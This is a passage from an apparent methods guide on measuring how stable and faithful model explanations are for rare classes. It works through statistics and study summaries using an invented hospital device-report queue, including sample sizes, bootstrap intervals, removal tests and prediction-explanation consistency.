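| XGBoost | 0.808 | 0.761 | 0.394 | 0.448 |
| LightGBM | 0.936 | 0.700 | 0.375 | 0.448 |
| CatBoost | 0.961 | 0.867 | 0.333 | 0.394 |

F1 combines the share of resignations that the model catches with the share of its predicted resignations that are correct, and a perfect model scores 1. LightGBM averaged 0.700, but scores for individual employees ranged from 0 to 0.89.

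The resignation data needed the most synthetic cases. If SMOTE made the classes equal, about 81% of the resignations in the training set were synthetic, compared with 64% of the departing customers and 57% of the bad credit risks. But the resignation data also had the most features, so the amount of synthetic data may not explain the drop. Scores are also hard to compare between datasets because the noise changed only numerical features, and just 7 of the 20 features in the credit data were numerical.

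On the original resignation data, the random forest scored 0.936 for stability, but its explanations may have been stable partly because it had learned little about resignations. Its accuracy was 83.7%, and a model that predicted no resignations would have scored about 84%. Văduva and colleagues do not report CIES by class, and a random sample of 100 employees would include only about 16 who resigned.

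None of the three datasets is nearly as imbalanced as the device queue, where serious injuries make up 2%. The experiment shows that a treatment for imbalance can make explanations less stable, but it doesn't show what happens when a class is very rare.

### Frost and the choice of neighbours

Vascotto, Blasone and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing reliability of explanations in unbalanced datasets*, studied a much rarer class. They trained a neural network on eight weather variables to recognise days with damaging frost in Polish municipalities. They used insurance claims to identify the frost events, which made up only 1% of the cases. On the test data, the network had an F1 of 1.00 for normal days and 0.51 for frost. If it missed frost as often as it raised false alarms, it caught about half of the roughly 300 frost events, and about half its alarms were wrong.

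To test stability, they compared each day's explanation with those of slightly altered versions of the same day, which they call neighbours. They made the neighbours in two ways. The simpler way adds random noise to each variable, which can produce weather that never occurs, such as a physically implausible combination of temperature and humidity.

The other way uses real data:

1. Sort the validation data into clusters of about ten similar days, and take the most central real day of each cluster, called its medoid.
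2. Find the cluster that the test day belongs to, and the five medoids nearest to that cluster's own.
3. Pick one of the five at random and move each variable of the test day a small random distance towards it, about 5% of the way on average.
4. Repeat to make 100 neighbours, and discard any that the network assigns to a different class from the original day.

If a test day has a standardised temperature of −2.0 and the chosen medoid has −1.0, a typical neighbour would have −1.95. The small step towards a real day makes an impossible combination less likely.

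The stability score is the average Spearman correlation between the day's explanation and those of its neighbours. With random noise, explanations from the integrated gradients method were less stable, and stability fell more for frost days than for normal days. The gap between the classes therefore depended partly on how the researchers edited the data. Similarly, if a tester deletes random words from incident reports, explanations for the rare class might look less stable than they would under realistic paraphrases.

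With the neighbours built from real data, the average scores for frost were:

| Explanation method | Average stability | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 77% | 16 points |
| Ensemble of the other three methods | 79% | 13 points |
| Integrated gradients | 89% | 8 points |
| DeepLIFT | 98% | 2 points |

The percentages are correlations multiplied by 100, so 77% does not mean that 77% of the explanations were stable. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and layerwise relevance propagation (LRP) all trace the network's output back to its inputs, but by different rules. LRP sometimes gave every variable a score of zero, which may partly explain its low average. The network and the frost events were the same in every row, so a tester who used only LRP would have found explanations for the rare class much less stable than one who used only DeepLIFT.

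The filter in step 4 keeps explanations of a different answer out of the stability score, but as a result the score doesn't show how often small changes alter the network's answer. If 60 of a day's 100 neighbours change class and the other 40 have almost the same explanation as the original, the day would still get a high score. This omission matters more for rare classes if they have smaller margins.

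Vascotto and colleagues chose their settings so that at least 95% of the neighbours in the validation data kept their class. If that figure covers all days together, it guarantees little about frost days, which made up only 1% of the data. Every neighbour of every frost day could change class and the overall rate could still be 99%. Discarded neighbours therefore need to be counted separately for each class.

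### Language models

Imbalanced data has also featured in several studies of language models, but they measured agreement, accuracy or confidence instead of the stability of rationales.

In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) gave four small open models rows of financial data as text. They asked for the probability that a company would go bankrupt (3.9% did), that an employee would lose their financial licence (2.1% did) or that a borrower would repay a loan (80.3% did). In a separate prompt, they named one feature at a time and asked whether its impact on the task would be positive, neutral or negative. They compared this answer with the direction of the feature's SHAP values, computed from 250 rows per dataset.

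On average, each model's answers matched SHAP for 25.0% to 57.2% of the features, depending on the model and on whether the prompt also asked for a reason. Random answers would match about 33% of the time. When the prompt asked for a reason, average agreement across the four models was 36% for bankruptcies, 40% for licences and 52% for loans. Agreement was lowest on the two tasks with the rarest classes, but rarity may not be the cause, because each task had only 12 to 20 features and the features differed between tasks.

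AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models' answers were based on the features' names, for example by treating anything called "profit" as good. The wording of the question may also have affected the answers, because a "positive impact on the classification task" could mean either that a feature raises the probability or that it is useful. The comparison covers what the models output about features in general, not their reasons in a particular case, and a random 250 rows of the licence data would contain only about five lost licences. The predictions also left little to explain, since two of the four models ranked employees worse than chance on the licence task.

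A language model can also get worse at a rare class when it learns to give reasons. Henrichsen and Krebs (2025), in *Two-Stage Reasoning-Infused Learning*, trained one version of a small Llama model to name the emotion in a short text and another version to write a reason first. A third model had written the reasons for the training data, after seeing each text with its correct label. These are the results for the 2,000 test texts:

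| Emotion | Test texts | Accuracy, label only | Accuracy, reason first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 695 | 73.5% | 75.5% |
| Sadness | 581 | 44.3% | 63.9% |
| Anger | 275 | 40.7% | 44.7% |
| Fear | 224 | 32.7% | 50.9% |
| Love | 159 | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Surprise | 66 | 13.8% | 1.5% |

Overall accuracy rose from 49.7% to 58.4%, but correct answers for "surprise" fell from about nine to one. The second version labelled most of the "surprise" texts as joy or sadness. Henrichsen and Krebs think that the third model wrote poor reasons for this rare emotion and that the classifier learned false patterns from them, but they did not test this. GPT-4.1, which had no training on the task, got 2.9% of the "surprise" texts right, so these texts may be hard to classify for other reasons too.

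The experiment measured label accuracy, but did not involve rewording the texts or comparing the rationales. It does show that asking for a rationale can make the labels for a rare class less accurate while the overall score improves. A tester working on the device queue should therefore recheck the accuracy of serious-injury labels after adding rationales.

The medical work comes closer to testing responsiveness. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several copies of a language model act as medical specialists. Each one picks out the evidence for its diagnosis, edits that evidence, for example by negating, replacing or adding findings, and checks how far the probability of the diagnosis falls.

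The study ran this test on emergency cases with common abdominal conditions, on published case reports that included more rare diseases, and on a second set of emergency cases. With Llama-3.1-8B, the edits lowered the probability of the diagnosis 78.8% of the time for the common conditions and 85.3% of the time for the case reports. Negating a finding in the case reports lowered the probability by a median of 0.41. For the common conditions, the most disruptive edit was adding a finding, which had a median effect of 0.16.

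This could mean that diagnoses of rare diseases depend more heavily on single findings, which would fit the idea that rare cases have small margins. But the published case reports were also more complex, and the researchers did not group the results by how common each disease was. They also left out every edit that changed the diagnosis, much like the filter in the frost study, so the figures exclude the cases where the evidence mattered most. They measured the model's confidence in its diagnosis but did not check whether its written reasoning stayed the same or changed correctly.

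None of these experiments shows whether rationales for a rare class change more under paraphrase than rationales for a common one. Testing that would require rewording reports from both classes and comparing the changes in their rationales with each class's noise floor. To isolate the effect of rarity, a researcher could train copies of one model on the same 200 serious-injury reports and vary only the number of other reports, from 200 to 9,800. The class would fall from 50% to 2% of the training data while its examples stayed the same, which would avoid the main ambiguity in the credit and lung-cancer results.

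## Sampling and reporting so that the rare class is visible

The overall answer flip rate barely depends on a class that makes up 2% of the cases. Suppose that harmless edits change the label on 25% of the serious-injury reports in the device queue and on 9.7% of the others. The overall rate is then

$$0.02 \times 0.25 + 0.98 \times 0.097 = 0.10$$

The overall rate would be 9.5% if the edits never changed a serious-injury label and 11.5% if they always did. Someone who saw only the overall rate could hardly tell whether the rare class was stable.

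When there are many labels, an average that weights them equally can still hide poor performance on the rare ones. Agarwal and colleagues averaged F1 this way on FDA device reports, and GPT-5 and a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters both scored 0.54. On the 181 rarest labels, however, GPT-5 scored 0.34 and Llama scored 0.12, a gap that Llama made up on more common labels.

### How many rare reports a test needs

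A random sample of 200 reports would contain about four serious injuries. Suppose the tester makes one edit to each, and one of the four labels flips. The measured rate is 25%, but the true rate could be almost anything. For small samples, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm \frac{z}{2n}\sqrt{4n\hat{p}(1-\hat{p}) + z^2}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

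Here $\hat{p}$ is the measured rate, $n$ is the number of reports, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. One flip in four gives an interval of about 0.05 to 0.70. The more familiar formula, $\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$, gives −0.17 to 0.67, which includes impossible negative rates. If none of the four labels flipped, the familiar formula would give an interval of zero width, as if the tester had proved the class stable, while the Wilson interval would run from 0 to 0.49.

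To estimate a rate near 0.15 to within 0.05, the tester needs

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.15 \times 0.85}{0.05^2} \approx 196$$

serious-injury reports. A random sample would have to include about 9,800 reports to contain that many.

Comparing two classes can take more. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula for the sample size. With one edit per report and independent groups, it becomes

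$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\, \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates $p_1$ and $p_2$. Detecting the difference between 25% and 9.7% takes 93 reports from each class. Detecting a difference between 15% and 10% takes 683, and the hospital would need a queue of about 34,000 reports to find that many serious injuries.

The tester therefore has to collect rare cases deliberately. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) makes the same argument for measuring accuracy when classes are extremely imbalanced. Stratified sampling, an established method, divides the cases into groups and samples each group separately. In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024), this method estimated accuracy on image data up to ten times as efficiently as random sampling. But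 such methods are usually designed to give a precise overall figure. If each group's share of the sample matches its share of the queue, a sample of 200 still contains only four serious injuries. To measure the rare class, the tester should take about as many reports from it as from the comparison group.

### True labels and predicted labels

"Serious-injury reports" can mean reports that describe a serious injury or reports that the model labels that way. Suppose a queue of 10,000 reports contains 200 of each, with 150 in common:

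| Reports | Number | Answer flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled "serious injury" | 150 | 18% |
| Real injuries that the model missed | 50 | 46% |
| False alarms | 50 | 30% |

The flip rate is 25% for the real injuries and 21% for the reports that the model labels as injuries. The tester should report both, because the first shows how reliably the system handles injured patients' reports and the second shows how far staff can rely on a "serious injury" label and its explanation.

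Only 50 of the 9,800 reports with other labels are missed injuries, so a random sample of 1,000 from that group would contain about five. The tester can instead sample more heavily from reports the model gave a fairly high probability of "serious injury". Suppose 800 of the 9,800 have a probability above 0.1. If the tester reads 400 of those and 450 of the other 9,000, each missed injury found in the high-probability group stands for 2 in the queue, and each one found in the low-probability group stands for 20.

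*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) tested this combination of grouping and weighting for estimating error rates. With a sample of 100 images of handwritten digits, the combination's mean squared error was about a ninth of that from random sampling. On breast cancer data, weighting by the model's scores without grouping did slightly worse than random sampling, because the scores predicted the errors poorly. The same could happen in the device queue if the model is confident about the injuries it misses.

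Mislabelling can also distort the rare class. If reviewers wrongly marked 1% of the 9,800 reports without a serious injury as serious injuries, those 98 reports would make up about a third of the class. Public labels have not been checked closely enough to rule this out. Agarwal and colleagues note that nobody has formally measured how consistently FDA staff assign them. Two clinicians should therefore independently read every report in the rare-class sample.

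### Matching the comparison group

Serious-injury reports may be longer than other reports, be harder to classify or have smaller margins. Any of these differences could affect stability. To separate their effects from the effect of the class, the tester can pair each serious-injury report with a report of similar length, difficulty and margin from another class. The tester could measure difficulty by the share of several other models that label the report correctly.

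Researchers can match pairs of texts much more closely when they compare demographic groups. In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) used sentence pairs such as "She is cynically false about her childhood" and the same sentence with "he" and "his". A tester can't match texts about injuries this closely, because changing the words that describe the injury changes the evidence for the label.

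Matching on margin also changes what the comparison measures. If a model has smaller margins for serious injuries because it saw few of them in training, those margins are part of the effect of rarity, and matching removes that part. *Causal Inference* (2017) warns more generally that adjusting for a consequence of a treatment, as if it were a prior characteristic, biases the estimate of the treatment's effect. The tester should therefore compare the rare class with both a random sample and a matched sample of other reports. The first comparison shows how much less stable the rare class is, and the second shows how much of that difference remains among similar reports.

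Some reports in the rare class may have no match. If 30 of the 200 serious-injury reports have smaller margins than any other report, the matched comparison can't include them. The tester should say how many reports were left out, because they may well be the least stable in the class.

### Running the edits and calculating intervals

Both groups should get the same number of edits, of the same kinds and strengths. The noise floor can differ between classes, so the tester should measure it separately for each.

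The intervals must also allow for the similarity between edits of the same report. Miller shows how much this can matter with an example from DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.44 points, but allowing for questions that shared a passage raised it to 1.34. If every report gets $m$ edits and the correlation between results from the same report is $r$, the variance is larger than for independent edits by a factor of

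$$1 + (m-1)r$$

At a correlation of 0.32, 1,000 edits spread evenly over 200 reports give about as much information as 440 independent edits. The same number spread over 20 reports gives only about as much as 60. Once a report has a few edits, adding another report helps more than adding more edits to the same one.

A case-level bootstrap allows for this correlation:

1. Draw 200 reports at random from the 200 in the class, putting each one back before the next draw. Some reports will appear several times and others not at all.
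2. Include every edit and every unedited run of each report drawn.
3. Calculate all the results for this new sample.
4. Repeat 10,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the values for each result.

The tester draws whole pairs for the matched comparison. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for language model evaluations, handles repeated runs of the same item and paired comparisons.

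The bootstrap is less reliable with only a few reports. If no label flips in a sample of four reports, none will flip in any redrawn sample, and the interval will have zero width. Bowyer and colleagues simulated samples of 3 to 100 cases and found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow. When the cases came in related groups, only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups gave accurate intervals at every sample size. For the device queue, this method would give each report its own flip rate and estimate how widely those rates vary around the class average. It is a better choice for 20 reports. With 200, the bootstrap should be adequate, and it also works for measures such as word overlap.

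### What happens when flipped answers are left out

Many stability measures count only edits that leave the model's answer unchanged, as the frost study did. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) includes this rule in its formulas. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) is stricter and requires the model's raw score for the predicted class to stay nearly the same. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) shrinks any edit that changes the predicted class until it no longer does, so images near the decision boundary may get gentler edits than the rest.

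This makes sense for judging an explanation method, but it can make a fragile class look stable. Suppose the tester makes five edits to each of 200 serious-injury reports and 200 reports with other labels. In reports with small margins, 55% of the edits change the answer. In the rest, about 5% do. When the answer stays the same, the top word changes after 40% of the edits to small-margin reports and 10% of the edits to the rest. The only large difference between the classes is how many small-margin reports they contain:

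| | Serious injury | Other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Edits to small-margin reports | 400 | 100 |
| Of these, answer unchanged | 180 | 45 |
| Edits to the rest | 600 | 900 |
| Of these, answer unchanged | 570 | 858 |
| Top-word flip rate, answer unchanged | 17.2% | 11.5% |
| Top-word flip rate if no cases had dropped out | 22% | 13% |

The last row applies the 40% and 10% rates to the original mix of reports. Leaving out the flipped answers reduces the gap between the classes from 9 points to 5.7. It can also make a worse model look better. If an update made the answer flip after every edit to a small-margin report, the top-word flip rate for serious injuries would fall to 10%, because only reports with larger margins would be left.

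Uncertain answers are the most likely to drop out. In *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, about 13% of the medical model's answers flipped, but only 1.6% of the 21% it was most certain about did.

Medical trials have a similar problem when patients die before researchers can measure their quality of life. If one treatment kills more of the frailest patients, its survivors may look healthier. Stensrud, Robins and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conditional separable effects* that comparing survivors does not give an average causal effect, even in a randomised trial. One alternative, described in *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), is to compare only patients who would survive under either treatment. Doctors can't observe which patients those are, but a tester comparing two models can run both on the same edited reports and keep only those where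 neither model changes its answer. This makes the comparison fairer, but it still leaves out the most fragile reports. It also can't be used to compare classes, because each report belongs to only one class.

The tester should always report three figures together: the answer flip rate, the change in explanations when the answer stays the same, and the change in explanations across all edits.

### Testing whether two classes differ

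Methods for comparing explanation quality between demographic groups also work for classes. Dai and colleagues scored the explanation for every case in three tabular datasets and averaged the scores for each group. They repeated this with five random splits of the data and compared the two groups' averages using a Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be higher than in the other. The difference was significant in 18.5% of 162 comparisons, including 5 of the 36 that measured stability under small changes to the input.

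Dhaini and colleagues applied the same test to individual texts instead of averages. They used five language models, the largest with 355 million parameters, and found significant gender differences in 72.4% of 5,040 comparisons. With five averages per group, a difference can be significant only if the groups barely overlap, while with a large set of individual texts even a tiny difference can be significant. The 72.4% rate therefore doesn't show that explanations are less fair for text than for tables. For the same reason, Dhaini and colleagues also calculated Cohen's $d$, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation. It was at least 0.2, the usual threshold for a small effect, in 54.8% of the comparisons.

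With a rare class, the greater risk is missing a large difference because the sample is small. An interval for the difference is more informative than a p-value alone, since it shows which differences the data can't rule out.

Such comparisons can be meaningless without unedited runs. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) had five models explain the same decision about people whose names suggested different races, religions or other groups. The explanations differed by an average of 30 words, and the differences on all eight measures were highly significant. But the test checked whether the median absolute difference was above zero. Absolute differences are never negative, so any variation would pass. The study reports no comparison between two names from the same group, which would have shown how much the text changes with any new name. When Veldanda kept the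 direction of the differences, explanations for racial minorities were only 2.2 words shorter on average, which was not significant.

Religion had the largest average effect in that study but was one of the smallest groups, with 40 pairs of explanations from eight scenarios. Veldanda warns that this result needs replication. A tester who ranks many rare labels by instability should expect some of the smallest classes to rank highest by chance.

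### Synthetic rare cases

If the queue has too few reports of serious injuries, a language model can write more, but these may be easier to classify than real ones. A model asked for a report of a serious injury caused by an infusion pump may write a textbook overdose in which the patient clearly stops breathing. Real reports can be vague, incomplete or mostly about the device. If the synthetic reports have larger margins, they will make the class look more stable than it is.

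Dhaini and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write a dataset of sentences about gender stereotypes. They checked some of the sentences by hand and found that trained models could classify them accurately. High accuracy shows that the labels are learnable, but it doesn't show that the sentences resemble what people write, because models would also classify artificially obvious examples accurately.

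Synthetic reports are also less independent than they look. If a model writes 200 reports by varying ten real ones, the bootstrap should resample from the ten originals, keeping each with all its variants. The tester should keep synthetic results separate from real ones and compare the two groups' lengths, margins and flip rates. If labels flip for 5% of the synthetic reports and 25% of the real ones, the synthetic reports can't be used to estimate the flip rate. They can still test situations missing from the real sample, such as a burn from an overheated battery.

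Selecting real cases because they are unstable causes a similar problem. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that only 0.16% of paraphrase pairs in a standard test set changed the model's answer, so the researchers collected 158 pairs that did. These pairs are useful for studying why answers flip, but their flip rate is 100% by design.

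Older reports from the same hospital are usually a better source than the FDA's database. The database has plenty of serious-injury reports, but manufacturers write many of them, so their style may differ from nurses' reports.

### A sample results table

These results for the device queue are invented. Each group has 200 reports, and each report has five paraphrases. "Other labels" means reports whose true label is not "serious injury". The brackets show 95% intervals from a case-level bootstrap.

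| | Serious injury (true label) | Serious injury (predicted label) | Other labels (random) | Other labels (matched) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer flip rate | 25.0% (21–29) | 21.0% (17–25) | 9.7% (7–12) | 22.0% (18–26) |
| Top-word flip rate, answer unchanged | 17.2% (14–20) | 15.9% (13–19) | 11.5% (9–14) | 16.0% (13–19) |
| Top-word flip rate, all edits | 31.9% (28–36) | 28.6% (25–33) | 17.8% (15–21) | 29.2% (25–33) |
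| Overlap of cited facts, unedited runs | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Overlap of cited facts, answer unchanged | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.64 |

The top word a user sees changes after 32% of the paraphrases of real serious-injury reports, compared with 18% for a random sample of other reports. When the answer stays the same, paraphrasing lowers the overlap of facts cited in the rationales by 0.17 for serious injuries and 0.09 for the random sample, after allowing for each group's noise floor.

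Most of the difference disappears in the matched comparison. The answer flip rate is only 3 points higher for serious injuries, and a bootstrap of the matched pairs might give an interval of −2 to 8 points. So serious-injury reports in this queue are less stable mainly because they differ from other reports in length, difficulty or margin. The hospital still has a problem, because the difference is larger among the unmatched reports its staff actually handle.

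An overall figure has to be weighted by the base rate. Pooling the real serious injuries with the random sample would give an answer flip rate of 17.4%, because serious injuries make up a far larger share of the test than of the queue. Weighting the two groups by 2% and 98% lowers the rate to 10%.

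## What a stable or unstable result says about the evidence

In the sample results for the device queue, paraphrasing changed the rationales for serious injuries more than those for other reports. These figures don't show whether any of the rationales were accurate. A rationale can stay the same under every paraphrase and still be false, and it can change after a harmless paraphrase because the paraphrase changed what the model relied on.

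### Stable and false, unstable and accurate

Suppose a model writes "The report describes serious harm" whenever it labels a report "serious injury". This stock phrase is stable, but it doesn't show a reviewer what the model used to choose the label. A specific rationale can also fail to show this, as with the earlier model that cites the breathing but relies only on the word "naloxone".

In the opposite case, the model switches cues and an accurate explanation switches with it. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with a two-part classifier. The first part picked about 20% of the words in a sentence from a film review, and the second part chose the label from those words alone, so the picked words were the model's evidence by design. The researchers then searched for synonym replacements that kept the label but changed the picked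 words as much as possible. When they could replace 10% of the words, 31.8% of the sentences had a version in which the model picked entirely different words, even counting synonyms as matches. At 20%, the figure was 50.5%.

A faithful explanation of those sentences would not have overlapped with the original explanation at all. Because the researchers searched for the worst replacements, the figures show that a model can use different evidence to predict the same label, but not how often ordinary paraphrases cause this. Ju and colleagues suggest leaving out low-confidence predictions, for which a model's reasoning is more random. In the device queue, that could remove many of the serious-injury reports the test is meant to examine.

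Two different rationales can also both be correct. In the earlier log-odds example, either cue, "stopped breathing" or "naloxone", is enough on its own at a base rate of 50%. A rationale that cites the breathing and one that cites the naloxone are therefore both accurate, though incomplete. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) warns that tests which remove one cause at a time miss such causes, because the effect persists after each removal.

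In the second classifier, where the base rate is 2%, removing either cue flips the label. A test that counts label changes would therefore rate both cues as important in this classifier and neither as important in the first, even though the cues have the same weights in both. Explanations for a rare class could look more faithful than those for a common class only because the rare class has smaller margins.

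### Eight possible results

Each edit gives three yes-or-no results. In the table below, the evidence counts as changed if the edit altered a fact relevant to the correct answer, and the explanation counts as changed only if the difference exceeds the noise floor. The flip rates FR(0) and FR(3) use only the first two columns.

| Evidence changed? | Answer changed? | Explanation changed? | Likely readings | Further test |
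|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | The model used the same evidence; or the rationale is a stock phrase or cites an unused fact | Remove the cited fact and see whether the probability falls |
| No | No | Yes | The model switched cues; or two cues are each enough; or the explanation is unreliable | Remove each cue alone, then both, from both versions |
| No | Yes | No | The rationale fits either answer | Check which answer the rationale supports |
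| No | Yes | Yes | The wording changed what the model relied on; or the model found a new justification for a chance flip | Rerun both versions, then restore the original words one at a time |
| Yes | No | No | The model did not use the changed fact; or the rationale ignores the case | Check whether the rationale still cites the old fact, and track the probability |
| Yes | No | Yes | Another cue was enough; or the rationale follows the text while the label depends on something else | Remove the newly cited fact |
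| Yes | Yes | No | The rationale is out of date; or it cites something true of both versions | Check the rationale against the edited text |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The explanation followed the model; or the model wrote a plausible story for the new label | Use the new rationale to predict the answer to another edit |

The result in most rows has both a harmless and a worrying interpretation, so the tester needs the information in the last column before calling an explanation faithful or unfaithful.

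### A flat battery and an overdose

One common report in the queue reads, "The pump's battery failed after an hour. A nurse fetched another pump. The patient was unharmed." The model labels it "malfunction" with a probability of 0.97 and gives the rationale "The battery failed." Five paraphrases of the report change neither the label nor the rationale, so it belongs in the first row. These results, and those for the overdose below, are invented.

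The further test, however, suggests that the model hardly used the fact about the battery, even though that fact was real. Removing the sentence about the battery lowers the probability only to 0.95. The mention of another pump still implies a fault, so the tester replaces both of the first two sentences with "A nurse checked the pump at noon." The correct label is now "no device problem", but the model still answers "malfunction", with a probability of 0.93. When the tester instead changes the last sentence to "The patient stopped breathing", the model answers "serious injury". It apparently labels any report without harm "malfunction". Herrewijnen and colleagues describe similar behaviour in language models that keep predicting a sentiment after someone has removed every word that expresses one.

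The overdose report belongs in the second row. After a paraphrase, the label is still "serious injury", but the rationale cites the naloxone instead of the breathing. Five unedited runs all cited the breathing, so noise is an unlikely cause. The tester removes the two findings from both versions:

| Findings removed | Probability of "serious injury", original | Probability of "serious injury", paraphrase |
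|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Stopped breathing | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Naloxone | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Both | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The model uses both findings, and either one is enough to keep the label. In the original, the breathing matters more. In the paraphrase, the two matter about equally, so it makes little difference which one the rationale cites. Each rationale cites evidence the model used but leaves some out. The tester could repeat the comparison, asking for every reason instead of the main one.

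A stability score would rank the battery report's explanation above the overdose report's, although the first is misleading and the second is mostly accurate.

### Cited findings in medical exam questions

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a removal test on 150 questions from US medical licensing exams. Six models each answered the questions and listed the clinical concepts behind their answers. The researchers removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. Their Causal Faithfulness Score is the share of cited concepts whose removal changed the answer:

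$$\text{CFS} = \frac{\text{cited concepts whose removal changes the answer}}{\text{all cited concepts}}$$

Overall, 23.3% of the cited concepts passed. The share was lowest for symptoms (19.2%), followed by pathology (21.2%), diagnostic findings (26.1%), treatments (31.1%) and anatomy (31.8%). Symptoms may score low because a case often lists several that point to the same diagnosis, so the others still support the answer when one is removed.

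The researchers also asked each question ten times without edits, at a temperature of 0.7. The table compares those runs with the removals:

| Model | Similarity of reasoning between runs | Unedited runs that gave a less common answer | Removals that changed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.89 | 8% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.83 | 17% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 0.66 | 8% | 33% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.88 | 9% | 13% |
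| MedGemma 27B | 0.84 | 4% | 23% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 0.79 | 27% | 28% |

DeepSeek-R1's reasoning varied most between runs, yet the concepts it cited affected its answers most often. MiniMax's reasoning was among the most consistent, but the concepts it cited had the least effect on its answers.

The third column also raises a problem with the fourth. The study describes no unedited rerun as a control for the removals, so some answers may have changed by chance. For OpenBioLLM, chance could account for nearly all the changes. The paper's worked example, a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect, counts "DiGeorge syndrome" and "hypoparathyroidism" as causal concepts. The first is the model's own diagnosis and the second is essentially the answer it chose, so removing either one doesn't test whether a finding in the case mattered.

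Bolla and colleagues found that the more consistently a model answered a question, the lower its score was (correlation −0.466). Correct answers also scored lower than incorrect ones (0.212 against 0.398). The researchers suspect that models reach many correct answers by a shortcut and then write a clinical justification. The results could also arise because a model that strongly favours one answer will repeat it in every run and keep it when any single concept is removed, even if it used all of them. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that redundant cues can distort the score, and they recommend removing several concepts together in future work. Either way, a consistent answer is not evidence that the model's explanation of it is faithful.

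Agreement between models was no better as a guide. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts. Bolla and colleagues warn that matching answers can hide different or after-the-fact reasoning. However, lists from separate runs of the same model overlapped about as little (3% to 14%), so much of the difference between models could be random variation or wording.

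### Does the explanation favour the answer?

*A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness* (Zhao and Daumé, 2025) provides a check on which answer a rationale supports, which is needed for the third row of the diagnostic table. In the paper's opening example, GPT-4 explains why a hotel review is truthful and also why the same review is deceptive. Both explanations cite the review's positive language, so that reason cannot account for choosing one label over the other.

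Their measure, prediction-explanation consistency (PEX), builds on the weight of evidence, which *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) traces back to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. It measures how far a piece of evidence shifts the log-odds of a hypothesis. In the version that Zhao and Daumé used in their experiments, the evidence is the rationale:

$$\text{PEX} = \ln\frac{P(a \mid q, e)}{P(\neg a \mid q, e)} - \ln\frac{P(a \mid q)}{P(\neg a \mid q)}$$

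Here $q$ is the question, $a$ is the model's answer, $\neg a$ is the opposite answer and $e$ is the rationale. Suppose the model assigns the pump report a 0.91 probability of "serious injury", and adding the rationale to the prompt raises it to 0.97. The log-odds rise from 2.31 to 3.48, so PEX is 1.16. If the probability instead fell to 0.80, PEX would be −0.93, and the rationale would count as evidence against the model's label.

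Zhao and Daumé tested three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on spotting fake hotel and product reviews. Depending on the model, 62% to 86% of the rationales had a negative score. Mistral averaged −5.6 on hotel reviews, so adding a rationale typically cut the odds of the model's answer by a factor of about 270. The change in the prompt may explain part of this drop, because the researchers had trained the models to label reviews without an added analysis. A tester could check this by also scoring a neutral sentence added in the same place.

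PEX would not flag the stock phrase "The report describes serious harm", because that phrase strongly supports "serious injury" over any other label. It would also miss a rationale about breathing from a model that used only the naloxone, if reading the rationale made the model more confident. A score near zero does not always indicate a problem, either. If the model's prediction already fully reflects the information about breathing, repeating it in the rationale may add little confidence.

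The measure requires access to probabilities, and Zhao and Daumé tested it only on tasks with two labels. For the device queue, the tester could compare "serious injury" with the next most likely label, since weight of evidence works for any two hypotheses.

### One reason or all of them

A rationale with several reasons also implies something about how they fit together. Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, tested this on explanations of why a text is or isn't toxic. Their method has three stages:

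1. The model says whether the text is toxic and lists its reasons.
2. The model sees its own list and says whether the answer needs any further reasons.
3. If the answer was "toxic", the model sees one reason at a time and says whether it is enough. If the answer was "not toxic", the model sees the list with one reason missing and says whether it needs more.

The third stage applies a different standard to each label because one serious violation is enough to make a text toxic, but a text is safe only if nothing in it is toxic. Each reason for "toxic" should be sufficient alone, and each reason for "not toxic" should be necessary.

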